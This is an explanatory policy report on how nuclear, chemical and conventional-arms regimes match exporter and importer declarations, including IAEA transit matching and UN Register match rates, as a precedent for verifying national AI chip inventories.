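# Reconciling exporter and importer declarations in nonproliferation regimes as a precedent for AI chip accounting

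## Two reports of one transfer, and why they matter for counting chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Governments that agreed to limit or monitor large-scale AI development would probably have to tell one another how many of these chips they hold. Suppose a state declares 60,000. An inspector can visit the data centres on the state's list and count their chips, but those visits would not reveal a data centre the state left out. The inspector may also have sales records from vendors, the companies that sell accelerators or servers containing them. If those records show 100,000 chips going to customers in that country, 40,000 are unaccounted for.

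*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes the same task in general form. A state declares the large AI clusters in its territory, and a verifier checks that it omitted none. The aids listed for this check include financial audits and information from data-centre suppliers. The paper classes both as supplementary mechanisms, less robust than the six main layers of verification it proposes.

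Arms-control regimes have made similar comparisons for decades, so there is evidence of how this one might go. Each comparison concerns a transfer, the movement of a controlled item from one country to another, which both countries may have to report. Three institutions collect most of these paired reports.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as the technical means of verifying the commitments states have made in their safeguards agreements. As part of this work, the IAEA matches the shipments of nuclear material that one state reports with the receipts that another state reports.

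The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons and controls the chemicals listed in its schedules, known as scheduled chemicals. Member states declare their imports and exports of these chemicals every year, and the OPCW compares the importers' declarations with the exporters'.

In 1991 the General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which it asks governments to report each year the major weapons they exported and imported. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) says the register's purpose is to promote transparency in armaments.

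### What a second report adds

A state that files the only report of a transfer can declare any number consistent with its other numbers. With a second report, a false number must also match a record the state does not control. A government that wants to hide 40,000 chips must then get vendors to falsify their books, buy from sellers whose books the inspector never sees, or invent exports and scrapped machines to explain the gap. These methods are possible, but they require accomplices or more false records, and an invented export can conflict with the supposed importer's report. UNODA's *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) calls the pairing of exporter and importer reports "a built-in verification mechanism", but adds that not all reported transfers match.

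The benefit of a second record depends on its independence. A vendor that the declaring state owns or controls may simply repeat the state's account. Exporter and importer may also both want secrecy, and if neither reports a transfer, comparing their records won't reveal it. A conflict between the records shows that at least one is wrong or that they measure different things. Agreement is weaker evidence because both records may still be incomplete.

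Mirror data are the exporter's and importer's separate records of the same transfer. The term comes from trade statistics, where it usually means the partner country's figure for the same flow, as in the UN working paper *Asymmetries in international merchandise trade statistics*. A discrepancy is a difference between the two reports that exceeds the regime's tolerance, so a higher tolerance produces fewer discrepancies from the same data. Discrepancies also include one-sided reports, where only the exporter or only the importer reports the transfer.

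One-sided reports need more care than they usually get. If the importer filed a report that omits the transfer, the two governments disagree, but the importer may simply have filed no report that year. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the current call for reports to the Register, asks governments that neither imported nor exported major weapons to submit a "nil report". A government that submits one has declared that it had no transfers, which an exporter's report can contradict.

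Inspectors also distinguish the correctness of a national declaration (a state's formal statement to an international body of what it holds, makes, imports or exports) from its completeness. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing the state should have declared. If a state declares 20,000 chips at one site and an inspector counts 20,000 there, that entry is correct, but the declaration is still incomplete if the state left out three other sites. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) links correctness to the assurance that no declared nuclear material has been diverted, and completeness to the assurance that no undeclared nuclear activities exist. For many years the agency concentrated on declared material, until its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme exposed the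 weakness of checking only what a state had chosen to declare.

Supplier records are useful mainly for checking whether a state's declaration is complete. An inspector at a declared site can check whether the declaration is correct without help from any exporter. But to learn of an undeclared site, the inspector needs a lead from outside the declaration, such as an exporter's record of a delivery that the importing state never reported.

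### How honest reports come to disagree

A discrepancy does not show that anyone lied. In ordinary trade statistics, exporter and importer figures differ even though most traders in most goods have nothing to hide. *Reflecting Methodological Causes of Bilateral Asymmetry for the Forthcoming Revision of IMTS* (Muryawan, Nyirongo and colleagues, 2021), a UN Statistics Division paper, attributes the gaps mainly to coverage, the choice of partner country and valuation, and to a lesser extent to time lags and confidentiality.

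A whole class of goods can appear in only one side's records when countries differ in which trade they count. European Union countries recorded about $4.5 billion of gold imports from South Africa in 2019, but South Africa's export statistics gave no figure for gold because they exclude exports from the special customs zones where the country processes imported ore. Chips that pass through a free-trade zone could be missing from one side's records for the same reason.

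The choice of partner country affects trade figures when goods travel through a third country. In 2014 Mexico recorded $10.0 billion of imports from Canada, but Canada recorded only $5.1 billion of exports to Mexico. Most of the difference consisted of Canadian goods that Mexico had bought from sellers in the United States. When Mexican statisticians added those goods to Canada's figure, along with a smaller amount from sellers outside North America, the gap shrank from $4.9 billion to $0.1 billion. That remaining $0.1 billion is the residual, the part of a discrepancy left after subtracting every documented explanation.

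The same exercise worked less well for trade between the United States and Mexico. The American export figure for 2014 exceeded the Mexican import figure by $45.3 billion, and corrections for indirect trade still left a gap of $7.4 billion. For 2010, the corrections went too far and turned an American excess of $18.2 billion into a shortfall of $9.1 billion. Corrections have errors of their own, so a small remaining gap is reassuring only if the corrections are sound.

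The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) reports a gap of about $10.2 billion between American and Mexican figures for semiconductor trade from the United States to Mexico in 2024. It attributes the gap to re-exports, which are goods that a country imports and then exports again without significant processing. The United States records re-exported chips as exports to Mexico, their last known destination, while Mexico records them as imports from the country that made them. Both practices follow the international manual for trade statistics. Correcting for the difference would require data on re-exports, but only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of theirs, and about 20% also report the origin.

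Valuation differences should be less of a problem for a chip inspector, who can count chips instead of comparing dollar values. Export values normally leave out international freight and insurance, while import values include them, so the dollar figures differ even when both sides record a shipment perfectly. Timing differences are harder to avoid, because a shipment that leaves port in late December counts toward one year's exports and the next year's imports.

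### The match rate and its denominator

The match rate is the share of transfers on which the two reports agree. It is of little use for judging how well a regime works unless one knows which transfers are included in the total.

In an invented year, there are ten transfers of AI chips. States A, B and C file reports, but state D never does. States must report any transfer above the declaration threshold of 1,000 chips, and some also report smaller transfers. Two reports agree only if they give the same number.

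| Transfer | Exporter's report | Importer's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B | 12,000 | 12,000 | Agree |
| 2. A to C | 5,000 | 5,000 | Agree |
| 3. B to C | 3,000 | 3,000 | Agree |
| 4. C to A | 2,000 | 2,000 | Agree |
| 5. A to B | 8,000 | None | One-sided |
| 6. A to D | 9,000 | None (D does not report) | One-sided |
| 7. D to C | None (D does not report) | 4,000 | One-sided |
| 8. B to A | 400 | 300 | Figures differ |
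| 9. A to C | 200 | None | One-sided |
| 10. C to B | 100 | None | One-sided |

Four transfers agree, whichever way one counts. The denominator changes:

| Share taken of | Agreeing transfers | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Transfers above the threshold | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Transfers between two reporting states | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Transfers above the threshold between two reporting states | 4 of 5 | 80% |

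A critic of the regime could quote 40% and a defender 80%, and both would be accurate. The higher rate fairly measures how carefully the reporting states keep records, because it excludes small transfers that nobody had to declare and a partner that never files. Those exclusions make it a poor measure of evasion. A smuggler would send chips to State D, and dropping D removes 13,000 chips from the denominator. The higher rate also excludes orders that a buyer splits into lots of 900.

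All four rates also count the missing 8,000 chips in transfer 5 as a single failure, and the two that ignore the threshold weight it the same as the missing 100 in transfer 10. If we count chips instead of transfers, and use the larger figure where two reports differ, the agreed share is 22,000 of 43,700 chips, or about half. None of these percentages would change if there were an eleventh transfer that nobody reported.

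Measures of value have the same weakness. The OECD's *Balanced trade statistics* divides the gap between the two reported figures by their sum. By that formula, the 2014 gap between the American export figure and the Mexican import figure is about 10%. The same gap is 19% of the American figure alone and 23% of the Mexican one.

### Flows, stocks and who keeps the second record

The ten transfers in the example are flows, meaning they happen over a period, as a year's imports do. A stock is what a country holds on a given day. Most existing regimes compare flows between states. For instance, states are asked to report each year's transfers to the Register, while UNODA describes data on military holdings as additional background that governments may provide. The proposal for chips would instead compare company sales with a national stock.

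Suppose vendors sold 15,000 chips into a country last year, and the country declares that it held 50,000 on 31 December. The two figures are compatible, but one year of sales does little to confirm the declaration. To test it, an inspector needs sales for every year back to the oldest chip still in use, and must then add chips that arrived by other routes, such as second-hand imports or domestic manufacture, and subtract those that the country exported, scrapped or lost. Nuclear accountants use a similar balance equation, in which opening stock plus additions minus removals should equal closing stock.

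Comparing stocks helps the inspector because concealed chips remain part of the true stock, and so of any honest declaration, for as long as the importing state keeps them, whereas a delivery concealed in 2024 affects only that year's comparison of flows. Timing also matters less, since 3,000 chips at sea on the last day of the year amount to 20% of the year's sales in this example but only 6% of the declared stock. The drawback is that old mistakes also persist. An unrecorded export from several years ago produces a discrepancy every year until someone finds the paperwork.

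Replacing the exporting state with a company matters at least as much. Two governments in the same regime report to the same body for the same year, using the same list of items and roughly the same form. A vendor keeps its ledger for its own purposes, and may record a customer's billing address where an inspector wants the location of the chips. The buyer may be a server manufacturer in another country that resells the chips in finished machines. Muryawan and colleagues note that even an exporting country may not know the actual destination when goods leave, and a chip company at the start of a longer chain could easily know less. A vendor also has no treaty obligation to show its books to anyone, so its home government would have to require disclosure or the company would have to volunteer it.

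Company records are more detailed than most trade statistics. An invoice lists a product, a quantity and a buyer, and a serial number can identify a single unit, so an inspector who finds a discrepancy can trace particular chips instead of arguing over totals.

A declaration above the vendors' figures also calls for a different response from one below them. No single company can report everything sold into a country, so the inspector has to add up several vendors' figures and will probably miss some sellers. An honest state that bought from other suppliers would therefore declare somewhat more than the vendors' total. If a state declares much less than that total, even after allowing for exports and scrapped machines, the gap needs an explanation.

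## Nuclear material since the 1970s: matching every shipment to a receipt

The IAEA pairs reported shipments of nuclear material with reported receipts, a process it calls transit matching. The agency's records go back to 1961, but most of the reporting duties come from the model safeguards agreement it drew up in the early 1970s for the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under that agreement, states without nuclear weapons must account for all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, including what they ship abroad and receive. Exports of nuclear equipment fall under a separate arrangement that began in 1993.

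### From two reports to an open case

States keep their nuclear accounts by material balance area, usually a facility or part of one, where the operator can measure whatever enters or leaves. Within each area, the operator divides material into batches, each treated as one unit for accounting, with its own name and a single set of measurements. A batch could be one cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process.

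An export reduces one area's inventory and an import increases another's, so each state files an inventory change report. Cain, Kovacic and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification*, give the deadline as 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened. Here is what the agency might receive for an invented shipment of one cylinder:

| Field | Shipper's report | Receiver's report |
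|---|---|---|
| Date of change | 17 June | 9 August |
| Report due | 30 July | 30 September |
| Batch name | K-117 | 0904 |
| Material code | Uranium hexafluoride | Uranium hexafluoride |
| Weight of uranium | 1,500.0 kg | 1,498.8 kg |
| Facility codes | From A1 to B7 | From A1 to B7 |

Both states can meet their deadlines and still leave the agency with a one-sided report for two months.

Software makes the first attempt at a match. Nardi, who ran the section that processed the data, describes the procedure in *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares*, a 1986 article in the IAEA's bulletin. The computer checked incoming reports for errors, listed the international shipments, and searched for a matching receipt from the destination country. It paired reports only if they agreed closely, including an identical batch name, so that it would almost never pair the wrong ones. It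 would therefore reject the match for the cylinder above.

Staff then search by hand. For this cylinder they would probably succeed quickly, because the facility codes agree and the weights are within 1.2 kg of each other. Matching takes more work when a receiver splits one shipped batch into several, or combines several into one, because staff then have to find a group of receipts that adds up to the shipment. Costantini (1990) notes in *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching* that the right reports are often hidden among many other transactions.

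If the manual search fails, the IAEA writes to the states. Every quarter it sends receiving states an Import Communication, which lists the material that other states say they shipped there. Twice a year it sends shipping states a Semi-Annual Statement, which includes the shipments that no receipt has confirmed. A state does not normally see its trading partner's reports to the agency, so a receiving state may first learn from the Import Communication that its records and its supplier's disagree.

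An unanswered case can lead to further questions and then to an inspection, according to *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, a 2019 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study by Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues. In addition to using the two reports, inspectors compare a facility's records with supporting documents, such as shipping invoices, and with what the state told the agency. States must also give advance notice of international transfers so inspectors can measure the material and seal the container before it leaves.

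### Why the receiver copies the shipper's weight

In the invented example, the receiver wrongly reported its own measurement. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) explains that receivers must first report the values the shipper declared and submit any correction afterwards. The study, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, also advises receivers to use the shipper's batch name where they have it.

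Under this rule, country B would report a receipt of 1,500.0 kg under the name K-117. The two reports would agree, so the software could close the case. After weighing the cylinder, B would correct its accounts by 1.2 kg, an adjustment called a shipper/receiver difference.

The rule separates matching, which shows whether the batch that left country A arrived in country B, from the later correction, which shows whether the two countries measured the same amount in it. Without this separation, ordinary measurement error would make a large share of honest transfers look like mismatches. The agency could instead widen the software's tolerance, but that would make it easier to pair the wrong batches or miss a small theft.

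When the receiver copies the shipper's weight, the two figures are not fully independent, and their agreement is no evidence that the weight is right. A receiver that never opened the container could report a perfect match. The evidence about quantity comes from the receiver's own measurement, which the IAEA evaluates separately. IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) reports that biased or poor measurements and accounting at 21 material balance areas led to statistically significant discrepancies in their balances, including shipper/receiver differences. The agency found no indication that anyone had diverted declared material.

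US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations require a licensee that receives certain nuclear material from abroad to fill in both the supplier's and the receiver's portions of the transaction report, which keeps the two sets of figures separate.

### How many transfers match

At the time of the 2016 Oak Ridge study, the IAEA received reports of about 900,000 nuclear transactions a year. About 500,000 of these were transfers, including movements between facilities in the same country. Software matched about 95% of domestic transfers but only about 25% of foreign ones.

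It would be easy to conclude that three quarters of international transfers never match. But 25% is the automatic rate, before any member of staff has looked at the rest. Nardi's figures for the 1980s show how far apart the automatic and final rates can be. His table counts records of international shipments, and one physical shipment usually needs more than one record:

| Year of shipment | Records | Matched by software | Matched by hand | Unmatched | Final match rate |
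|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 | 98% |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 | 99% |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 | 99% |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 | 91% |
| 1986, to the end of May | 3,533 | 720 | 943 | 1,870 | 47% |

The regime eventually paired nearly every shipment report with a receipt, but mainly through clerical work. Over the first three years, software matched 19% of the records, and staff raised the total to almost 99%.

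The last two rows look worse largely because those shipments were still recent. Nardi attributes most of the open cases from late 1985 and early 1986 to receipts that had not yet reached the agency, because material was still in transit or the reporting period had not ended. The same system could therefore have had a reported match rate of 99% or 47%, depending on which year's shipments were counted. A match rate for recent transfers needs to be reported with its date and the number of transfers it covers.

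The table also omits importers' reports that have no corresponding shipment report. The search starts from shipment reports, so 99% is the share of reported shipments that were matched to a receipt.

From 1982 to the third quarter of 1985, the records that remained unmatched involved quantities far below a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which one could not rule out making a nuclear explosive. Nardi does not make clear whether he means each record or all of them together, which matters because a state could divert material in many small lots.

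There seems to be no public final matching rate for recent years. Gilligan and colleagues give only the automatic rates and recommend that the IAEA add matching statistics to its annual Safeguards Implementation Report. IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) counts states with late reports in its account of the year's difficulties, but that account doesn't give the share of transfers left unmatched. Any claim that the agency still resolves 99% would be a guess.

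The automatic matching rates may also be out of date. Frazar and colleagues repeated the 95% and 25% figures in 2019, but took them from a study their laboratory published in 2017. The IAEA finished modernising its safeguards software in May 2018, which could have improved automatic matching.

The automatic matching rate for foreign transfers was already about 26% in 1985, calculated by dividing Nardi's machine matches by all the records for that year. The rate was about the same thirty years later, despite faster computers, although the two rates may not count exactly the same things.

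The amount of manual work also depends on what share of transfers are foreign, which the 2016 study does not report. If a tenth of the 500,000 transfers were foreign, software would match 88% of all transfers and leave 60,000 for staff to handle. Foreign transfers would account for 37,500 of those.

### Why software misses true pairs

In the 1980s the main obstacle was that receivers often did not know the shipper's batch name, or replaced it with one that suited their own operations. The problem remained in 2015, when *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg) said that efforts to get receivers to report the shipper's batch name alongside their own had met with varying success.

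They also propose using the container's identification number as a clue. Exporter and importer may give a batch of uranium different names, but they handle the same steel cylinder. However, states were not required to report this number, and it only helps if people copy it correctly. Slides on uranium cylinders by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2013), part of the US Department of Energy, list errors in reading and recording these numbers among the problems for safeguards. Serial numbers on chips would also identify the physical item, unlike invoice numbers, but people could misread or misrecord them too.

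A second difficulty is that the NPT does not oblige nuclear-weapon states to accept the same safeguards as other members, but these states take part in most international transfers of nuclear material. They therefore agreed to notify the IAEA of their imports and exports voluntarily, under INFCIRC/207. When two of these states trade, one may report a shipment that the other chooses not to, leaving the IAEA with only one side's report even though neither has broken a rule. Reports under INFCIRC/207 can also omit data fields that other states must fill in, which leaves the software with too little to compare.

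The match rate for these transfers partly reflects how governments interpret a voluntary commitment. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that nuclear-weapon states agree in advance which transfers they will report, name a single contact for all their reports to the IAEA, and consider revising the thresholds in INFCIRC/207. In an earlier Oak Ridge paper for the IAEA's 2014 safeguards symposium, Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker similarly called for a common set of best reporting practices for these states.

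Wrong country codes can also prevent a match, sometimes in combination with other errors. In one of Nardi's examples, country A ships material to country B but enters the code for country X. B correctly reports a receipt from A, but under a different batch name. The software searches X's receipts and finds nothing. Staff cannot trace the shipment by destination or batch name, so the case stays open until someone notices the mistakes.

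Finally, a receipt may be missing because the receiver hid the delivery, as Iran did with an import of uranium. This leaves the same gap in the database as a late report, and late reports are common enough to make the two hard to tell apart. According to IAEA figures for 2018, 18 states sent more than a fifth of their accounting reports over 40 days late, and several states failed to give advance notice of transfers and receipts. However, Gilligan and colleagues concluded that inaccurate reports were delaying transit matching more than late ones.

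Many errors start at the facility, and the national authority passes them on. The IAEA found in 2019 that authorities in 20 states with safeguarded facilities had only limited ability to check operators' data before forwarding them. This may help explain the gap between 95% and 25%, because an authority can compare the records from both ends of a domestic transfer and correct them before it reports, but for an export it has only its own side's records.

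### Two cases from Oak Ridge

In February 2016 Oak Ridge brought together officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority. They split into two groups to work through reporting problems in a fictional state called Neptune. The laboratory published two of the problems without the groups' answers, but its recommendations suggest how to approach them.

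In the first, Neptune reports an export of material from one of its facilities, and the IAEA replies that the code for the foreign recipient belongs to a decommissioned facility. Neptune's authority should first find out where the material went by checking the exporter's shipping documents and asking its counterpart in the receiving country directly. Most likely, the exporter's software still contains an old code and the material went to another plant. Neptune can then correct the code without changing the batch name or weight, and the IAEA can look for the receipt under the right facility.

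It would be a mistake, though, to try other codes until one produced a match. If the material really did go to the closed site, the old code is correct, and changing it would close the case by erasing evidence that the receiving state has something to explain. Better software would help earlier, by warning the exporter about an obsolete code before the report left Neptune.

In the second case, Neptune has reported an export, and two weeks later it learns that the ship had mechanical trouble and returned without making the delivery. The report was accurate when Neptune filed it, but Neptune's accounts now understate its holdings. If nobody amends them, the IAEA will list the shipment in an Import Communication to the intended recipient, which will truthfully answer that nothing arrived. To the IAEA, this would look the same as an importer denying a real delivery.

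Neptune should promptly tell both the IAEA and the recipient. It could then use the reporting system's deletion procedure to remove the export entry, so that no shipment is left waiting for a receipt. Alternatively, it could keep the entry and record the material's return. This would preserve the record of the material's two weeks outside the facility, but the IAEA would have to link the return to the original export so that the export doesn't stay open. Whichever method Neptune and the IAEA agree on, the accounts should end up showing where the material is.

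A second attempt at delivery can also cause a mismatch. If Neptune ships the same batch again and files a new export report without dealing with the first, the agency will have two reported shipments and only one receipt, so one of the shipments can never be matched.

### Forty years of attempted repairs

The IAEA knew about most of these problems by the early 1980s. In 1981 it convened outside advisers, who concentrated on getting states to agree on how to identify batches, and in 1984 it convened advisers again to review the results. The agency then began circulating a list of national contacts so that states could settle queries directly. It also started handling tiny shipments separately, such as samples weighing a few milligrams, so that they would not delay work on the important ones. It considered giving every member state the full list of facility codes.

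In January 1989 an expert system, a program that imitates the judgement of experienced staff, replaced the manual procedure for matching international transfers. Costantini says it was meant to reduce the labour involved substantially. It helped staff find the right receipt, but it could not make states report uniformly.

After the 1984 review, nobody studied transit matching extensively until Oak Ridge did in 2013. According to the laboratory's 2016 report, states let unmatched transfers stay open for "months, years, or even decades", though it does not give the number that stayed open for decades. Delay makes a case harder to resolve because staff leave and companies discard their records.

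The way the agency reports open cases is partly to blame. Officials at the 2016 meeting said its lists did not explain clearly enough what was wrong with each report, and asked for more detail. But many states also do not respond adequately, and a letter about a missing receipt achieves little without a reply. According to the IAEA, in 2018 a quarter of states had no established safeguards authority or no responsive contact, and in another quarter the authority did not respond satisfactorily to the agency's requests. These shares overstate the problem for transit matching, because many states have little or no nuclear material.

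Oak Ridge's advice on this point is mostly administrative: an e-mail address that stays the same when staff change, yearly training, and regular meetings with facilities and trading partners. Oak Ridge also suggests bilateral agreements under which each side would notify the other of shipments and confirm receipts. This seems the most promising idea, since two states could then fix a wrong code or batch name before either reported to the IAEA.

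Frazar and colleagues built a prototype shared ledger on a blockchain that compares reports as soon as states enter them and scores each possible pair. The score falls if the weights or item counts differ, or if the dates are further apart than a set limit, initially 60 days. An inspector could see from a partial match what to ask about, which makes it more useful than a bare "unmatched". The team concedes that existing automated systems could provide instant comparison and scoring without a blockchain.

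A more basic limitation is that the prototype treats two reports as a possible match only if they share a batch name, so it would miss many of the pairs that staff now have to find by hand. The team tested it on simulated data. The software also required every state authority to be able to read the others' records, which the team considers unfeasible under present safeguards.

Gilligan and colleagues also propose that the IAEA publish the number of unmatched transfers by country, once it has settled what to count. They expect the publicity to make governments prioritize these cases. The agency would have to define the count carefully, because a large nuclear exporter with good records could easily have more unmatched transfers than a small importer that seldom reports.

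## The UN Register of Conventional Arms since 1991: public reports with no follow-up

The UN General Assembly created the Register on 9 December 1991, in resolution 46/36 L. Proposals for such a register date back at least to the end of the First World War, but they made headway only after the Cold War ended and the Gulf War showed the dangers of uncontrolled arms sales (Chalmers and Greene, *Developing the UN Register*, 1997). The resolution aimed to prevent "excessive and destabilizing" build-ups of arms. Governments that could see their neighbours' purchases would be less likely to misjudge them, and others might notice a dangerous build-up early.

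States began reporting in 1993, on transfers made in 1992. The Register covers seven categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Later reviews lowered the size limits for artillery and warships and added armed drones and portable anti-aircraft missiles. The UN now asks for reports on small arms too, but the match rates below are for the seven main categories.

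Exporters report how many items in each category they sent to each country, and importers report how many they received from each country. Naming the type of weapon is optional. Russia, for instance, reported sending 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without giving the model.

Reporting to the Register is voluntary. Government experts reviewing it for the United Nations (2003) recalled an earlier group's view that the Register was a confidence-building measure, not a control mechanism.

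### Who follows up a mismatch

The Secretariat, the UN staff who run the Register, has no apparent mandate to pursue a mismatch. A UN expert group that reviewed the Register (2016) wanted the Secretariat to publish reports promptly and to encourage governments to submit them. The role the group described does not include asking two governments why their figures differ, whereas the OPCW writes to states about discrepancies in their chemical declarations. In 2016 one senior official oversaw the Register, and the group was still considering whether that official needed a full-time assistant.

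The experts have left governments to reconcile their own reports. In 1997 they encouraged states to consult one another to prevent or resolve discrepancies, and to name a contact for queries. Such consultation can work. South Africa reported exporting two Impala aircraft to Cameroon in 1997, while Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa checked, found its own mistake and sent the UN a correction (Chalmers and Greene, 1999, *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*). But nothing would have happened if South Africa had ignored the difference.

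The reports are public, so anyone can compare them, and the Register's website has a page for this. The match rates that follow come from outside researchers.

### Four match rates

In their 1997 reports, exporters listed 152 transfers made in 1996. Of these, 96 went to countries that also took part in the Register, and 40 matched the importer's report, which is 42% of the 96 or 26% of the 152. A year later, Chalmers and Greene described the match rate as stuck at about 40%. The United States, the largest exporter, did worse than other major exporters in both years, with 18% of its reported exports matching in the first and 24% in the second.

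The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2015) found 50 transfers in 2014 between states that had both submitted reports to the Register for that year. The two reports agreed exactly in 5 cases and gave different numbers in 6. In the other 39, one government left the transfer out.

SIPRI published this count in September 2015, when several large exporters, including Russia, China and France, appeared not to have filed yet. Late reports raised the total for 2014 to 56 states. Lateness does not explain the 39 one-sided reports, because both governments in each case had already filed. Further reports would mainly have added new cases to the 50.

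*Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019), another SIPRI study, gives a fuller count. Exporters filed 306 lines, each of which is one entry for a transfer in a state's report. Wezeman excluded 141 with no report from the importing state, 78 for items outside the Register's definitions or with mistaken numbers, and 6 from Italy that named no recipient. Of the remaining 81, 20 matched. On the import side, 20 of 53 comparable lines matched. This seems to be the most recent published count.

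| Year of transfers | Count by | Share taken of | Matches | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Chalmers and Greene | 96 reported exports to participating states | 40 | 42% |
| 2014 | SIPRI | 50 transfers between states that had both filed | 5 | 10% |
| 2017 | Wezeman | 81 export lines to participating states | 20 | 25% |
| 2017 | Wezeman | 53 import lines from participating states | 20 | 38% |

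The apparent improvement between 2014 and 2017 is mostly due to a difference in method. Wezeman accepted differences of up to 25% as matches, while the 2014 rate allows none. If a similar tolerance had turned all six differing numbers into matches, the 2014 rate would have been 22%. Wezeman also calculated separate rates for exports and imports, so neither covers every transfer between reporting states. If the 61 unmatched export lines and 33 unmatched import lines all concern separate transfers, 20 of 114 transfers matched, or 18%. If every unmatched import line describes the same transfer as an unmatched export line, the rate is 20 of 81, or 25%. Both figures are close to the adjusted 2014 rate of 22%.

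The 1996 rate is most comparable to the 25% for 2017, because both are shares of exporters' reports. The comparison suggests that exporters' and importers' reports matched less often in 2017, although the two counts may have defined a match differently.

Counting weapons instead of lines is also misleading. Exporters reported 24,524 weapons for 2017, including those sent to countries that filed nothing. Of these, 6,061 matched, which is again 25%. But 5,920 of the matched weapons were missiles or launchers. In the other six categories, only 141 of 4,601 weapons matched, or 3%. A few large, well-recorded orders can dominate a count of units, and the same could happen with chips.

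All these rates are lower than the 99% that the IAEA reached for nuclear shipments in the early 1980s, but IAEA staff found most of those matches by hand, and nobody does that for the Register. Some of the Register's mismatches would probably disappear if someone did, but Wezeman's matching was already generous, and he had corrected the category of some entries beforehand.

### Why the two reports differ

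Exporters and importers sometimes count different events. The United States does not report weapons it leases or lends, because it still owns them, but the country that receives them often reports an import. The two governments may also date the same transfer differently. The United States handed over several F-16 fighters to Iraq in 2014 but did not report them for that year, possibly because they did not arrive in Iraq until 2015.

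The United Kingdom's reporting method produced a discrepancy even though the government wasn't hiding the sale. It reported exporting 8 Typhoon fighters in 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said it had delivered 11 to Saudi Arabia. The government explained elsewhere that it reported an annual average based on multi-year export licences rather than actual deliveries.

Suppose a licence covers 24 aircraft over three years, and the manufacturer delivers 5, then 8, then 11. The government would report 8 each year. Its figure would be wrong in the first and third years, but the three-year total would be exact. An inspector comparing chip licences with deliveries could see similar gaps in annual figures, and should add up several years of figures before concluding that chips are missing.

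The Typhoon case also shows the value of a third source. Saudi Arabia had never reported to the Register, so the figure that contradicted the British one came from BAE rather than the importer. BAE also acknowledged deliveries of Storm Shadow cruise missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2013, but gave no number. Its statement showed that the British reports, which had never mentioned these missiles, were incomplete, but not how many missiles they had omitted.

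Other discrepancies are mistakes, including some by governments with ample staff. The United States reported delivering 20 F-16s to Egypt in 2013, although it had delivered only 8 before suspending most military aid. It left out 12 F-16s for Oman in 2014. It also left out five new patrol aircraft for India while reporting the anti-ship missiles that went with them. SIPRI identified the missing deliveries from other sources, including publications by the Pentagon, the State Department and the manufacturers, so the United States was probably not trying to conceal them. An inspector could not count on finding similar omissions by a secretive state, because this method works best on governments that publish a lot.

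The categories are also open to interpretation. Ireland listed six imported machine guns under battle tanks. Of the United Kingdom's 35 export entries for 2014, only two were militarily significant, and most of the rest were old ships for scrap or vintage vehicles and aircraft for museums and collectors. These entries clutter the register and are likely to lack a matching import report if the importing government sees no reason to report a museum piece.

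Weapons that cross the border in pieces pose a harder problem. India assembled Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft from kits or built them under licence, but did not report them as imports. Exporters generally leave out such kits too. States may report what they acquire from domestic production, but only four did so for 2021, according to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research article *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022). A chip regime would need to decide early whether a shipment of unassembled parts counts as a transfer.

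Governments also withhold some numbers, especially for missiles, because ammunition stocks reveal how long a country could fight. For 2017, Australia reported importing missiles or launchers from the United States but entered the quantity as "Not declared", while the American report gave the quantity as four.

Sometimes the exporter and importer both leave out the same transfer, and match rates cannot capture this. Russia announced the delivery of at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus in 2017. Both countries filed reports with the Register, but neither included the delivery.

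Perfect agreement between importer and exporter reports can also be suspicious. Iran's reports for the Register's first five years all exactly matched those its suppliers had already submitted. Chalmers and Greene suggest that consistently perfect matches may mean governments have "fixed" their answers beforehand, and they consider some discrepancies healthy. An importer can also copy a published export report, and the Register, unlike the IAEA, does not require a separate measurement afterwards.

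Chalmers and Greene nevertheless concluded that discrepancies rarely seemed intended to mislead, and the cases here mostly support that conclusion. But the Register is poorly suited to catching deception, so the lack of proven cases is weak evidence that deception was rare.

### One side's word for most of the trade

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defends the Register mainly as a way to build trust between governments and give early warning of trouble. It estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. In its 2022 paper on small arms in Ukraine, the office also claimed that pairing exporter and importer reports provides a built-in check.

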